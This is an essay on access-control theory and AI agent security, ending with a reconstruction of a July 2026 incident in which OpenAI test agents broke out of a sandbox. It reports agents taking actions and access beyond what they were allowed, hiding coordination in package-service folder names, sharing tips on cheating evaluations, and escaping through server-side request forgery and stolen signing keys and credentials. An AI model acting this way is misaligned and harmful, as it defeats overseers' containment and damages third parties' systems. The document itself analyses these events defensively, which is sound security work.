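# When AI agents can break access controls: the difference between what an agent may do and what it can do

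## How access controls are meant to limit a program

Access control is the part of computer security that determines which people and programs may use which files, devices and network services. Software or hardware checks each request against a list of permissions, then grants or refuses it. The need arose when several people began to share one computer, and most of the main ideas come from a few papers from the early 1970s. Companies now also use access controls to limit AI agents, which read files, run code and call online services on someone's behalf. An agent that can find flaws in software may be able to do things its permissions forbid, in which case its owner can no longer tell from the permissions what the agent could reach.

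*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a large language model with a set of tools and a memory. The model only produces text, some of which is a request to use a tool, for instance to read a file. Ordinary software, which is also part of the agent, detects the request, carries it out and returns the result to the model as text. Access controls act on the tools and this software, at the point where a request is carried out.

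### One request, step by step

Suppose a company runs a coding agent on a server and asks it to fix a failing test. The model writes a request to read the project's settings file. The software around the model passes the request to the operating system's kernel, the core program that has full control of the machine and that other programs go through to reach the disk and the network.

The kernel must identify the source of each request without relying on the source to identify itself. Lampson's *Protection* (1971) illustrates this with programs that send each other messages. If program 6389 sends the numbers 31, 45 and 9, the receiver gets 6389, 31, 45 and 9. The system supplies the first number, so the sender cannot forge it. Operating systems do something similar when they attach a user account to every running program.

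*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) observes that systems of this kind in practice group running programs under broad identities such as user accounts. If a developer starts the coding agent from a personal account, the kernel treats the agent as the developer and gives it the same permissions.

Once the account is identified, the kernel looks up what that account may do with the settings file. It finds "read" among the entries and decides to allow the request. It enforces that decision by returning the file's contents. Without a "read" entry, it would return an error and no data.

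*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, compares access control to a wall around each protected object, with one door and a guard at the door. The guard's decision matters only if the wall has no other opening.

### The access matrix

Lampson described the whole list of permissions as a table, the access matrix. Each row stands for someone or something that can make requests, each column for a thing to protect, and each cell holds the kinds of access allowed. For the company's server, a small part of it might look like this:

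| | Source code | Test results | Payroll file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | read, write | read | none |
| Payroll program | none | none | read, write |
| Administrator | read, write | read, write | owner |

Real systems rarely store the whole table, since most cells are empty. As Miller and colleagues explain, a system can store each column with the object it describes, as an access control list. A payroll file's list, for example, names those who may use the file. Or the system can store each row with the requester, who then holds a set of tokens called capabilities, one for each accessible object. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may access the object it names.

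AI researchers also use "capability" for what a model is able to do, such as write a working program or find a flaw in one. An agent can have this kind of capability without the other, so it helps to call the ticket that grants access an *object capability* and the model's skill an *AI capability*. Authorisation is what the system's owner permits, and it is separate from both. An agent might have neither an object capability for the payroll file nor authorisation to read it, yet still have the AI capability to get at it.

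Even in a system with no flaws, what a program can reach depends on more than one cell of the table. Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether a user named O'Hara could get access to a file X in any way. To answer that, someone has to check whether O'Hara has access to X, then whether O'Hara can change the permissions on X, then whether O'Hara can change who may change them, and so on. In the table above, the coding agent has no access to payroll, but the administrator, as "owner", can add "read" to the agent's row at any time, and so can anything that can act as the administrator.

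Credentials make that last step easy. A credential is anything used to prove identity to a check, such as a password, a cryptographic key, or an access token. The check establishes only that the requester has the credential. If the agent finds the administrator's password in a file it is allowed to read, and uses it, the system treats the agent as the administrator from then on, even though every later check works as designed.

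### Least privilege

The standard advice for filling in the matrix is the principle of least privilege, which is to give each program and user only the privileges the job requires. The first benefit Saltzer and Schroeder give is that it limits the damage from an accident or error. They also recommended denying all access by default and listing the exceptions. A mistake in a list of permissions usually blocks something legitimate, and a user soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions allows something it shouldn't and may go unnoticed for years.

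Limiting a program to the permissions it needs is harder for an agent than for a phone app. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at several companies and universities, points out that an app does a fixed set of tasks, so its developer can state the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. A user gives an agent its task in ordinary language, and the task shifts during the work, so nobody can list the minimum permissions in advance.

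One of the paper's cases concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown destinations but let one network diagnostic run without it. An attacker used that exception to send secrets off the machine through instructions hidden in a code file. The exemption allowed more than a harmless diagnostic, so the list of exempt commands was wrong, and it would have been wrong even if it had been enforced perfectly.

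### The reference monitor and its three conditions

Least privilege concerns which permissions a program has. Those permissions limit the program only if a mechanism enforces them. The basic text on such mechanisms is *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. It addresses the threat of a user with a legitimate account who writes programs to seize control from inside. It proposes a defence called the *reference monitor*, in which a system checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of authorised references. The mechanism that does the checking must always be invoked, be tamper-proof, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

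Every request must be checked, because a hostile program can use any request that skips the check. Saltzer and Schroeder called this requirement complete mediation and extended it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when systems tend to relax their checks. They were also wary of systems that save time by reusing the results of earlier checks, because if the owner withdraws a permission and the system still relies on an earlier approval, the withdrawal has no effect.

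A mechanism can also fail because a program tampers with it, in which case the checks still run but all pass. Saltzer and Schroeder's example is the descriptor register, a piece of hardware that holds the lowest memory address a program may use and the number of locations beyond it. The processor compares every memory reference with those two values. If any program could load new values into the register, it could give itself access to all of memory. The hardware therefore accepts new values only from the supervisor, the privileged program that manages the others, and another safeguard stops ordinary programs from switching themselves into the privileged state.

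The checking mechanism must be small enough for people to examine completely, because its flaws do not show up in normal use. Ordinary users rarely attempt access that should be denied. Hiring people to attempt it cannot establish that the system is secure either. Anderson reported that no known "tiger team", a group assigned to break into a system, had yet failed, and added that a failure would have left the system's security unknown, since the next team might be better. Confidence therefore has to come from examining the mechanism itself.

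Anderson tested GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day running on a Honeywell computer, against these conditions. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which made it a kind of reference monitor. But a program had to call on GCOS to read or write data, and most of GCOS ran with the memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. If GCOS itself is counted as the mechanism, then with its supporting software it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. The operating systems that most agents run on today are much larger. Anderson thought the record of successful break-ins was enough to show that the system was not protected from tampering.

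The *trusted computing base* is everything that has to work correctly for an access control to hold. The glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* from NIST, the US standards agency, defines the base as including all the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce a security policy. Settings are also part of the base. The entry of the same name in ATIS's telecommunications industry glossary says that correct enforcement depends on correct mechanisms, on the protection of those mechanisms and on the correct entry of the policy's parameters. "Trusted" here means that if a component fails, the protection fails with it.

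### Flaws and sandboxes

A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets someone break a security rule. *Vulnerability*, a page from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the reporting of such flaws, traces them to software defects, configuration choices, design decisions and unexpected interactions between systems. Two programs that are each free of defects can still form a vulnerability together. An *exploit* is a working method of using a vulnerability. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, so there is no patch. CERT/CC avoids that term and refers to newly discovered vulnerabilities for which no patch exists.

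*Privilege escalation* means gaining permissions that nobody granted, usually by exploiting a flaw or using a found credential. Ji and colleagues distinguish horizontal escalation, which reaches another user's resources, from vertical escalation, which reaches an administrator's powers. According to Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1068 Exploitation for Privilege Escalation*, the flaws that matter most for vertical escalation usually lie in operating system components and other software that runs with high permissions. In the matrix, an attacker who takes control of such a program acts from the program's row, while the entries in the attacker's own row stay the same.

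For some defences, it is easy to calculate how long they can withstand an attacker. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. That is enough if the attacker must type each one at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million a second would get through them all in under half a second. Most access controls don't allow such a calculation, because trying every combination doesn't defeat them. The attacker instead searches for an error in the implementation. How long that takes depends on how many errors there are and who is looking, and Saltzer and Schroeder judged it very difficult to estimate reliably.

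Since flaws are hard to rule out, people who run untrusted code usually put it in a *sandbox*, an environment that limits what the code can access. Two common kinds of sandbox differ in what they share with the rest of the machine.

A *container* gives an application its own view of the operating system, as if it had the server to itself. *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017) explains that a container's package should hold only the files the application itself needs, while the host machine's kernel supplies everything else. All containers on a host therefore share one kernel, which is part of each container's trusted computing base.

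A *virtual machine* is a simulated computer with its own kernel. It runs on a *hypervisor*, which NIST defines as the component that manages the guest operating systems and controls the flow of instructions between them and the physical hardware. NIST also says the hypervisor is responsible for isolating the virtual machines on a host from one another. A program that takes over a virtual machine's kernel must still get past the hypervisor to control the host. A container uses the host's own kernel, so a program that takes over that kernel controls the host.

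### The assumption of a passive program

Lampson remarked that a community of friendly and infallible users would need no protection. According to Anderson, commercial designers had considered only a benign environment, in which any apparent violation was presumably an accident, and had built controls to contain accidents and errors. Anderson proposed the reference monitor to deal with users who might violate controls deliberately.

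The theory has therefore allowed for a hostile program from the start, but everyday practice relies on a weaker safeguard, which is that most programs don't look for ways around their restrictions. A payroll program has bugs, and an outsider may use one to take it over, but it won't search for a way out on its own. An administrator who grants it slightly too much access, or who delays patching a machine that only the payroll program can reach, is relying on this, which is usually reasonable with conventional software.

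Writers on agent security disagree about whether to carry the assumption over. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* drops it. Its security model treats the AI model as untrusted and as a possible attacker of the trusted computing base. Any interface the agent can reach must therefore withstand hostile use, much as a kernel must safely handle whatever a hostile program sends it. But the paper's eleven main case studies all involve an outside attacker who manipulates the agent.

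Ji and colleagues make the same assumption explicitly. Their system, SEAgent, labels each agent, tool and database, tracks how information flows among them, and blocks tool calls that break a policy. They define "privilege escalation" more broadly than usual, as any action outside the smallest set that the user's request requires, so an agent that sent one needless email would have escalated. An agent could escalate on its own under this definition, but to narrow the problem, they assume that agents escalate only when adversarial input from outside prompts them to. They also assume that the tools come from a trusted supplier.

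In all five routes of attack in the SEAgent study, someone or something other than the agent is at fault: a malicious user, a doctored tool result, a poisoned database, a misleading message from another agent, or an untrustworthy third-party agent. SEAgent stopped every attack in the benchmark tests. This is good evidence about agents misled by an outsider, but the tests did not include an agent that meets a refusal during an ordinary task and starts, unprompted, to look for a way around it.

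## The argument that permissions stop limiting a capable agent

If an agent may respond to a refusal by looking for a way around it, its owner needs to know whether the list of permissions still limits what it can do. The argument that it does not runs as follows:

1. Access controls consist of software, hardware and settings, and most of them contain flaws.
2. Some AI agents can find such flaws and use them.
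3. Every service that a permission opens to an agent is more software for the agent to attack.
4. Therefore the actions that an agent's permissions allow no longer set an upper limit on the actions it can carry out.

An agent's *granted set* contains the actions that its permissions explicitly allow. Its *reachable set* contains everything it could in fact bring about, including through other programs and exploited flaws. For the coding agent on the company's server, the granted set consists of reading the source code, writing the source code and reading the test results. Whether the reachable set includes reading the payroll file depends on the kernel, the payroll program, any passwords left in the source code, and how good the agent is at finding flaws.

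Let *s* be the agent's hacking skill, treated as a single number for simplicity. Suppose each flaw in the software around the agent takes a skill of at least *d* to exploit. The agent can use every flaw for which *d* ≤ *s*, so its reachable set R(*s*) can grow with skill but never shrink, meaning that R(*s*₁) ⊆ R(*s*₂) whenever *s*₁ < *s*₂. The granted set doesn't depend on *s*. A small rise in skill can add a great deal to the reachable set, because a successful exploit gives the agent access to new software, which may have easier flaws than the software it started with.

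*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes an early experiment in which an agent running on GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of publicly known but unpatched vulnerabilities. GPT-3.5 and the vulnerability scanners in the comparison exploited none. Both models are now old, but the experiment shows that an owner who replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 would have made the agent much more capable without changing its permissions.

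The third premise is that a new permission can add more to the reachable set than to the granted set. Suppose the company lets the coding agent download software packages from an internal server. This adds one entry to the granted set, but the reachable set also gains whatever the agent can do by exploiting the package server, which has its own privileges and network connections. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recounts how OpenAI's agents used a service of this kind to get around network restrictions in the July 2026 intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face.

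### Permission and authority

Programs could cause effects beyond those they were directly granted long before any program could hack. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) distinguishes a program's *permissions*, which determine what it may do to the objects it can access directly, from its *authority*, which covers all the effects it can cause, either directly or through permitted interactions with other programs.

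In one example, Alice has permission to read a file and to send messages to Bob, who has no permission to read the file. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, he has authority to read it, although his permissions haven't changed and nobody has broken a rule. A found password is similar, because every check that accepts it is working as designed.

Bob's authority depends on what Alice does with her permissions. Miller and Shapiro describe two ways to work out an upper limit on it. An analyst can look only at the arrangement of permissions and assume that any program passes on whatever it can. This can reliably show that Bob can't do something, but otherwise it shows only that he might be able to. The analyst can also consider how some of the programs behave. If Alice is a program that sends Bob only the number of lines in the file, Bob's authority is much smaller than the arrangement alone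 would suggest.

If Bob is an agent that can hack and he takes control of Alice, her code no longer restricts what she sends, so the limit that relied on her code fails. The cruder limit still holds, because it already allows for Alice passing on everything. It fails only if Bob breaks the kernel, or whatever else enforces the permissions, or finds a channel that the analysis left out. Miller and Shapiro set both possibilities aside because they were studying models of access control, not implementations.

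Many ordinary systems give programs far more authority than their jobs need. Miller and Shapiro compare two standard Unix programs that can each copy a file. One receives two file names and opens the files itself, so it must run with access to every file its user might name. The command shell opens the two files for the other program and hands over only those, so that program could do its job with no other access. An agent that runs under a developer's account is like the program that receives names.

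### The confused deputy

An agent can also cause effects outside its permissions by getting a more privileged program to act on its behalf. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the classic case, which comes from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code, in a system directory. Customers could run it and name a file to receive debugging output. The company also wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so it gave the compiler a licence to write files in the system directory, where the statistics file was. The same directory held the company's billing records. A customer who had learned the name of the billing file named it as the file for the debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had a licence to write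 in that directory, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

The customer had permission to run the compiler and to name an output file, but not to write to the billing file. Hardy could not find a faulty line of code either. The code that wrote the debugging output was originally correct, and became wrong when someone gave the compiler its licence. Changing the compiler's permissions had therefore let every customer do more without changing any customer's own permissions.

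The obvious repairs didn't work well. The compiler could not simply refuse output files in the system directory, because some customers might have a legitimate reason to write there. Checking for the billing file by name would have meant changing the compiler again for each new sensitive file. Tymshare then added a way for the compiler to state whether it was using its own licence or the customer's permissions, but some programs needed more than two such roles. The last time Hardy wrote out the conditions for a program to open a file, they took fourteen logical operators.

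Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's inability to keep its two sources of authority apart. He came to prefer object capabilities as the solution. An object capability is an unforgeable ticket that both identifies an object and grants access to it. The compiler would hold a ticket for the statistics file, and the customer would give it a ticket for the output file. A customer without a ticket for the billing file could not give the compiler one. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later formally defined the problem in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* and proved that access control and object capabilities are fundamentally different mechanisms, rather than two ways to express the same protection.

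An AI agent can be the deputy, if an outsider uses text to persuade it to misuse its owner's permissions. It can also be the customer, trying each privileged program around it to see what that program will do on request. The argument here concerns this second role.

### What can be proved about a set of permissions

Since permissions can change and spread, an owner might want a program that determines from a system's rules whether a given right could ever reach a user or agent that shouldn't have it. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) proved that no such program can work for every system.

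Their model is the access matrix plus a finite list of commands that change it. Each command checks whether certain cells contain certain rights. If they do, it carries out a fixed series of operations, each of which adds or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a row or column. A command *leaks* a right if it puts the right into a cell that did not contain it. A starting matrix is *safe* for a right if no sequence of commands ever leaks that right.

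Tripunitara and Li give an example in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* that a person can work out in a minute. Alice owns a file, and nobody has the right to read it. The only command that grants "read" requires the person granting it to have "read" already. Since nobody has it, nobody can ever get it, and the system is safe for "read". It is not safe for "own", because anyone who creates a new file becomes its owner.

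To show that no procedure works in general, Harrison and colleagues built a protection system that simulates a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape of cells. Each row of the matrix represents a cell, and a chain of "own" rights puts the rows in order. Other rights record the symbol in each cell, the position of the machine's head and its current state. Each command carries out one step of the machine. One particular right appears in the matrix if and only if the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can determine, for every Turing machine, whether it will reach its final state, so no algorithm can determine safety for every protection system. They add that there is even a single protection system for which no algorithm gives the right answer for all starting matrices.

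The problem is decidable in the special case where each command performs only one operation. A command then cannot create a row and also give it rights, and one new row is as useful as many. According to the original proof, the shortest leak needs at most *g*(|S| + 1)(|O| + 1) + 1 commands, where *g* is the number of kinds of right, |S| the number of requesters and |O| the number of objects, with requesters counted as objects too. For the company's small table, with three kinds of right, three requesters and six objects, the limit is 3 × 4 × 7 + 1 = 85 commands, and a computer could search the possibilities.

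Tripunitara and Li found that this proof wrongly ignored commands that delete rights. Deletions can matter because a right that is deleted from a cell and later restored counts as a leak. Their corrected proof shows that the special case is still decidable. This case has little practical use because on most systems a user who creates a file becomes its owner in the same step, which takes two operations. Harrison and colleagues themselves called the one-operation systems "not terribly realistic". Forbidding the creation of new rows and columns also makes safety decidable, but the computation can take impractically long.

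This theorem does not prove that permissions cannot limit an AI agent. It concerns systems without bugs, where every command runs exactly as written, every test takes place, and only a command can change the matrix. The model cannot represent an exploited flaw, so the theorem does not support the premises about flaws and hacking. It also does not rule out a safety proof for a particular system. Miller and Shapiro complain that people often misread it as ruling out such proofs, and cite three protection systems for which researchers had shown safety to be decidable.

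A skilled agent makes one piece of advice in the 1976 paper harder to follow. An administrator can usually grant any right to anyone, so a system that includes the administrator is trivially unsafe. Harrison and colleagues recommend deleting such reliable parties from the matrix before testing it, on the assumption that they won't misuse their rights. If an agent can take over the administrator's software, that assumption no longer holds, and a result of "safe" may be wrong even though its proof is correct.

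### Steps that are each allowed

An agent can also exceed what its owner intended without an exploit or a deputy, by combining actions that its permissions allow. Chu calls this *semantic privilege escalation* and defines it as a sequence of tool calls in which each call is authorised but the combined effect exceeds the intended scope.

Suppose the coding agent may read the source code, which contains a customer's access key, and may also post bug reports on a public website. If the agent quotes the lines containing the key in a bug report, it makes the key public. An access control that checks each call separately has to allow both actions, because the access matrix doesn't record what the owner intended by granting the two permissions together.

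Reviewing the combinations in advance is rarely practical. An agent with 20 permitted actions has 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible sequences of five. Chu mentions rules that apply to the whole task, such as never sending email to an address outside the user's contacts. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends information flow control, in which the system labels data by origin and restricts where data with each label may go. This is difficult with a language model because the model mixes everything it reads, so the only cautious choice is to give its output the labels of all its inputs. Before long everything has every label, and the labels are useless.

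So the reachable set extends beyond the granted set even when *s* is zero. An agent's hacking skill widens this existing gap, and the objections to the argument are mostly about how much that matters.

### Human intruders posed the same problem

For half a century, companies have faced hostile users like those described in Anderson's report, and they still use access controls. If human hackers have not made permissions meaningless, it is not obvious why AI agents would.

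Neither the problem nor the theory is new, as the objection says, but in practice companies have relied on few of their account holders having both the skill and the inclination to get past access controls. In a firm of 200 people, perhaps two could do it. Copies of one AI model have much the same skill, so if one of 200 such agents can find a way past a control, probably all of them can. Agents also work fast. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), an alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, reports that the July intrusion involved about 17,000 actions in under two days.

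Employees also risk losing their jobs or being prosecuted if they exploit a flaw they find. Alston & Bird (2026), another US law firm, notes that a person who knowingly exploited an unknown vulnerability to enter another organisation's systems would be committing a crime, but that the question becomes more complex when an autonomous agent does it. Whatever restrains an agent has to come instead from its training or its surroundings.

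### Many controls have no usable flaw

The premises are that *most* controls have flaws and that *some* agents can exploit them. It doesn't follow that this agent can get past this control. The payroll file may be on a computer with no connection to the agent's. Or the mechanism that controls the agent's access to it may be small enough for someone to have checked it completely. And however clever the agent is, it won't be able to guess a long random key.

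*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* rejects the strong form of the argument, that a sufficiently capable agent will always find a weakness in whatever confines it. It argues that the controls failed in July because they did not cover every route out, which does not show that containment is inherently ineffective. This seems correct as far as it goes, since an incident in which agents got through a badly placed opening is weak evidence about a system that has no such opening. But the paper grants that such a system is difficult to build when containment depends on large, general-purpose services.

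The paper also says that one advantage of explicit security policies is that an owner can tighten them step by step. Removing actions from the permitted list never permits anything new. But the paper says this on the condition that enforcement is correct and stays the same, and the argument puts that condition in doubt. Removing an entry from the granted set shrinks the reachable set only if the software that enforces the removal works, or if the removal also cuts the agent off from a service it could have attacked.

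The objection defeats the claim that a skilled agent can reach anything, but it leaves a weaker claim standing: the owner can't tell from the permissions what the agent can reach. Two servers may have identical permission lists, even though the kernel enforcing one list has an unpatched flaw and the kernel enforcing the other doesn't. The owner has to examine the kernels to find out which server has the flaw.

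### Being able is not being willing

The reachable set contains what an agent could do, which may differ from what it does, just as most people could break a neighbour's window but few do. If a model has learned to stop when it meets a refusal, the granted set may describe its behaviour quite well, even if its reachable set is large.

A capable agent may still choose to stay within its permissions, and later evidence bears on how far anyone can count on that. But an access control is supposed to work whatever the program behind the request is trying to do. If an agent stays within its permissions only by choice, the owner is relying on the model's good behaviour, and the limit lasts only as long as that behaviour does. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that good behaviour reduces the burden on other defences, but holds that security must not rest on it alone.

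An agent's willingness is also less stable than its ability. An attacker who plants instructions in a document can sometimes get a well-behaved agent to do things it would not otherwise do, and can then use the agent's skill as well as its permissions. An easily misled agent is still a poor target if it can reach very little, but an agent that can reach a great deal has to resist every attempt.

### Permissions still define a breach

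A last objection is that permissions have a purpose besides limiting a program. They establish what counts as a violation, which matters to courts and to whoever monitors the logs.

The leading US case concerns Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia who took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He used his own valid credentials, but his department's policy forbade searches for personal purposes. A jury convicted him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which covers anyone who accesses a computer without authorisation or "exceeds authorized access". In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction by six votes to three. It held that a person exceeds authorised access by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases. Under this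 test, which the Court described as "gates-up-or-down", someone with access to Folder Y but not Folder X breaks the provision by taking information from Folder X, but not by using the contents of Folder Y for a forbidden purpose.

This test does not depend on how hard the gate is to force. If a person may not enter Folder X, a flaw that makes entry easy does not make it authorised, and there is no obvious reason why an AI agent's skill at getting in should do so either. By the same logic, the sequences that Chu describes are hard to address in law. An agent that reads a key it may read and then posts to a site where it may post has met only open gates, like Van Buren at his terminal. The clause the Court interpreted probably does not cover that agent, though other laws might.

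In a footnote, the Court declined to decide whether only technical limits on access count as gates or whether limits in contracts and policies count too, as the digital-rights group EFF explains. The choice would matter in a case like Tymshare's. The operating system allowed the write to the billing file, so the gate was arguably up if only technical limits count. If policies also count, the gate would have been down, because any company policy would have forbidden the write.

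It is also unsettled who is responsible when an agent gets past an access control. According to the law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a federal appeals court held in August 2026 that when a customer sends Perplexity's AI agent to act on Amazon's website, the customer, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. In that case, the agent was doing what its user had asked. Cohen and colleagues report that no court has yet addressed how to measure intent when an agent breaks in unasked. They suggest that a company which switched off a model's safeguards and left it an outside connection could be liable for recklessness. But the provision they rely on punishes someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and *then* recklessly causes damage, so a prosecutor would still have to show that somebody intended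 the access. The closest precedent they cite is a 1991 ruling that upheld the conviction of a man whose self-replicating program had spread across university, government and military computers without further direction from him.

Permissions also give a monitoring system a clear test for suspicious events, which is whether the agent acted outside its granted set. But someone still has to notice the event. Cohen and colleagues report that Anthropic's models also gained access to the systems of three organisations during security tests, and that two of the three had not detected it before Anthropic reviewed its own records, even though the access was clearly unauthorised. An exploit may also bypass the check that would have recorded it.

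The objection therefore succeeds, but it only narrows the argument. However skilled agents become, authorisation still determines what an agent may do, and so what its owner may complain of afterwards. But it no longer reliably predicts what the agent can do, unless the owner also has evidence about the software that enforces it and about every service the agent can contact.

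## Diagnosing a real failure: the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped a test environment that was meant to have no internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They crossed several boundaries on the way, which failed for different reasons. Others who run agents need to know those reasons because the fix depends on the cause. For example, patching software doesn't stop an agent from using a leaked password.

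The technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026 has enough detail to ask, at each boundary, what the agents were allowed to do, what failed, and what they could do afterwards. The failures are of four kinds:

- an unknown flaw, or zero-day
- a known flaw that the owner has not yet patched
- an exposed or shared credential
- a permitted function used in an unintended way, so that the agent never leaves its granted set

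OpenAI wrote this account of the failure of its own controls, so outside confirmation matters. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face's investigation had already found the name of OpenAI's package server and an outside storage account that the agents used. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work. The study covers only 7 to 13 July, and the researchers did not check OpenAI's technical account.

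The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each ask an agent to exploit a specified flaw in a program and retrieve a secret string as proof. An internal research model carried out most of the intrusion into Hugging Face, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, also took part. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and some of those may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with each other.

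| Boundary | What the agents were granted | What failed | What they gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package service | Installing software packages | Permitted function used in an unintended way | A message board |
| Administrator role of the package service | An ordinary login, shared by many agents | Shared credential and unknown flaw | Control of the service |
| Sandbox's virtual machine | Running code inside the sandbox | OpenAI has not disclosed it | Full control of the virtual machine |
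| Outbound network controls | Contact with the package service | Unknown flaw in the package service | The public internet |
| Hugging Face's workers | Nothing beyond what any member of the public may do | Exposed credentials and unknown flaws | Commands run on 41 workers |
| Hugging Face's clusters | Nothing | Credentials found on the workers | Administrator-level control |
| OpenAI's research cluster | Nothing | Known but unpatched flaw | Administrator control and stored secrets |

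### The package service

A coding agent needs to install packages of other people's software. OpenAI did not want its agents to download these from the internet, so it ran its own copy of Artifactory, a JFrog program that fetches packages and stores them for later use. The agents could contact Artifactory, which could contact the internet.

On 12 May, an agent in a training run could not get a file it needed. It left a note in Artifactory asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began to leave their own. The shared login that OpenAI had given them for installing packages was all they needed to exchange these notes.

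OpenAI removed the shared login in early July for reasons related to a different breach. On 8 July, agents started a new board by writing messages in folder names. METR found that this required only the permissions needed to install packages. As METR understands it, Artifactory was never designed to keep its users' activity separate.

So the agents used no exploit at this boundary. OpenAI meant to isolate them from one another, but the service's permissions did not enforce this. Each agent could leave a trace where the others could read it, which was enough for them to communicate, much as Alice could pass a file's contents to Bob in Miller and Shapiro's example. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also used an outside wiki site as a message board, where they shared tips on cheating in evaluations.

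More than 50 agents joined the July board within a few hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 had taken part, out of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, and they had sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The board changed what each agent could reach. Let R(*s*, *K*) be the set of things an agent with skill *s* can reach if it knows a collection *K* of passwords, flaws and techniques. Two agents that pool their knowledge can reach R(*s*, *K*₁ ∪ *K*₂), which may be larger than R(*s*, *K*₁) and R(*s*, *K*₂) combined. For example, if one agent knows of a flaw in a server that only account holders can contact, and another has an account, they can break in only by pooling what they know. METR found that the agents reached milestones they could not have reached separately. An owner who assesses each agent as if it works alone will therefore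 underestimate what a group of them can do.

### The administrator role

Agents twice became administrators of Artifactory by exploiting an unknown flaw. On 26 June, they started from the ordinary shared login and sent a forged request to an old function for renewing logins. The function accepted the request and returned a valid administrator login. The agents then created administrator accounts and installed extensions that ran commands on the server.

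The agents started from the shared login and used the flaw to raise its privileges. OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July, after the agents' heavy use had made it unavailable. It rebuilt the service without the shared login and blocked the flawed function. The rebuilt service came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, but agents were using it to reach the internet again a little under 47 hours later.

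The agents at first failed to become administrators of the rebuilt service. On 13 July, they found another unknown flaw, in how Artifactory processed one type of package, which let them run their own code inside the service. They then stole the signing key, which the service uses to mark logins as genuine. Anyone with that key can create a login that the service will accept for any user, including an administrator. The agents could therefore act with the permissions in any row of the access matrix.

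### The virtual machine and the outbound network controls

The sandbox ran inside a virtual machine. On 9 July, one agent gained root access to that virtual machine, which means full control of its operating system, and later that night a second agent did the same independently. OpenAI does not say how they did it, so this failure can't be assigned to any of the four kinds. OpenAI does not describe either agent breaking through the hypervisor to the physical computer underneath.

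The second agent then tried to contact the internet, but the outbound network controls blocked it, and its root access did not let it change them. The controls did allow agents to contact Artifactory, which had its own internet access. The agent used a previously unknown flaw to make Artifactory send requests to destinations the agent chose. This type of flaw is called server-side request forgery, and agents had found another one in May.

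The agent contacted only Artifactory, the package service, and only Artifactory contacted the internet, so the traffic complied with the network rules for both. Like Tymshare's compiler in Hardy's story, Artifactory used its own permission to serve a request from a party that lacked that permission, in this case the agent.

The virtual machine was probably not the most important boundary. Agents reached a public website through Artifactory just after midnight on 8 July, more than a day before any of them had root access to the virtual machine, so they would have had a way out even if the virtual machine had held.

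### Hugging Face's workers and clusters

Once on the internet, the agents looked for credentials that people had published by mistake. By 9 July, they had one for an account with a storage provider that OpenAI calls Organization 1, and they used the account to store files for later attacks. They also took over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to anyone, with no login required. The agents had full control inside that customer's container, but Modal confirmed that they had not compromised its platform or broken its isolation.

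On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials with upload permission in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Hugging Face lets its users publish datasets, so uploading one was a permitted function for the people whose credentials the agents had taken. Servers called workers open each new dataset to prepare it for display.

The next day, an agent uploaded a dataset that caused a worker to return some of its own private files, including credentials for Hugging Face's production systems. A different flaw then allowed agents to run commands. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, describes both flaws as zero-days. Hugging Face's early account, as summarised in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), mentioned two paths to running code. OpenAI's later reconstruction is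 more useful for a diagnosis because it shows that agents had production credentials before they could run any commands.

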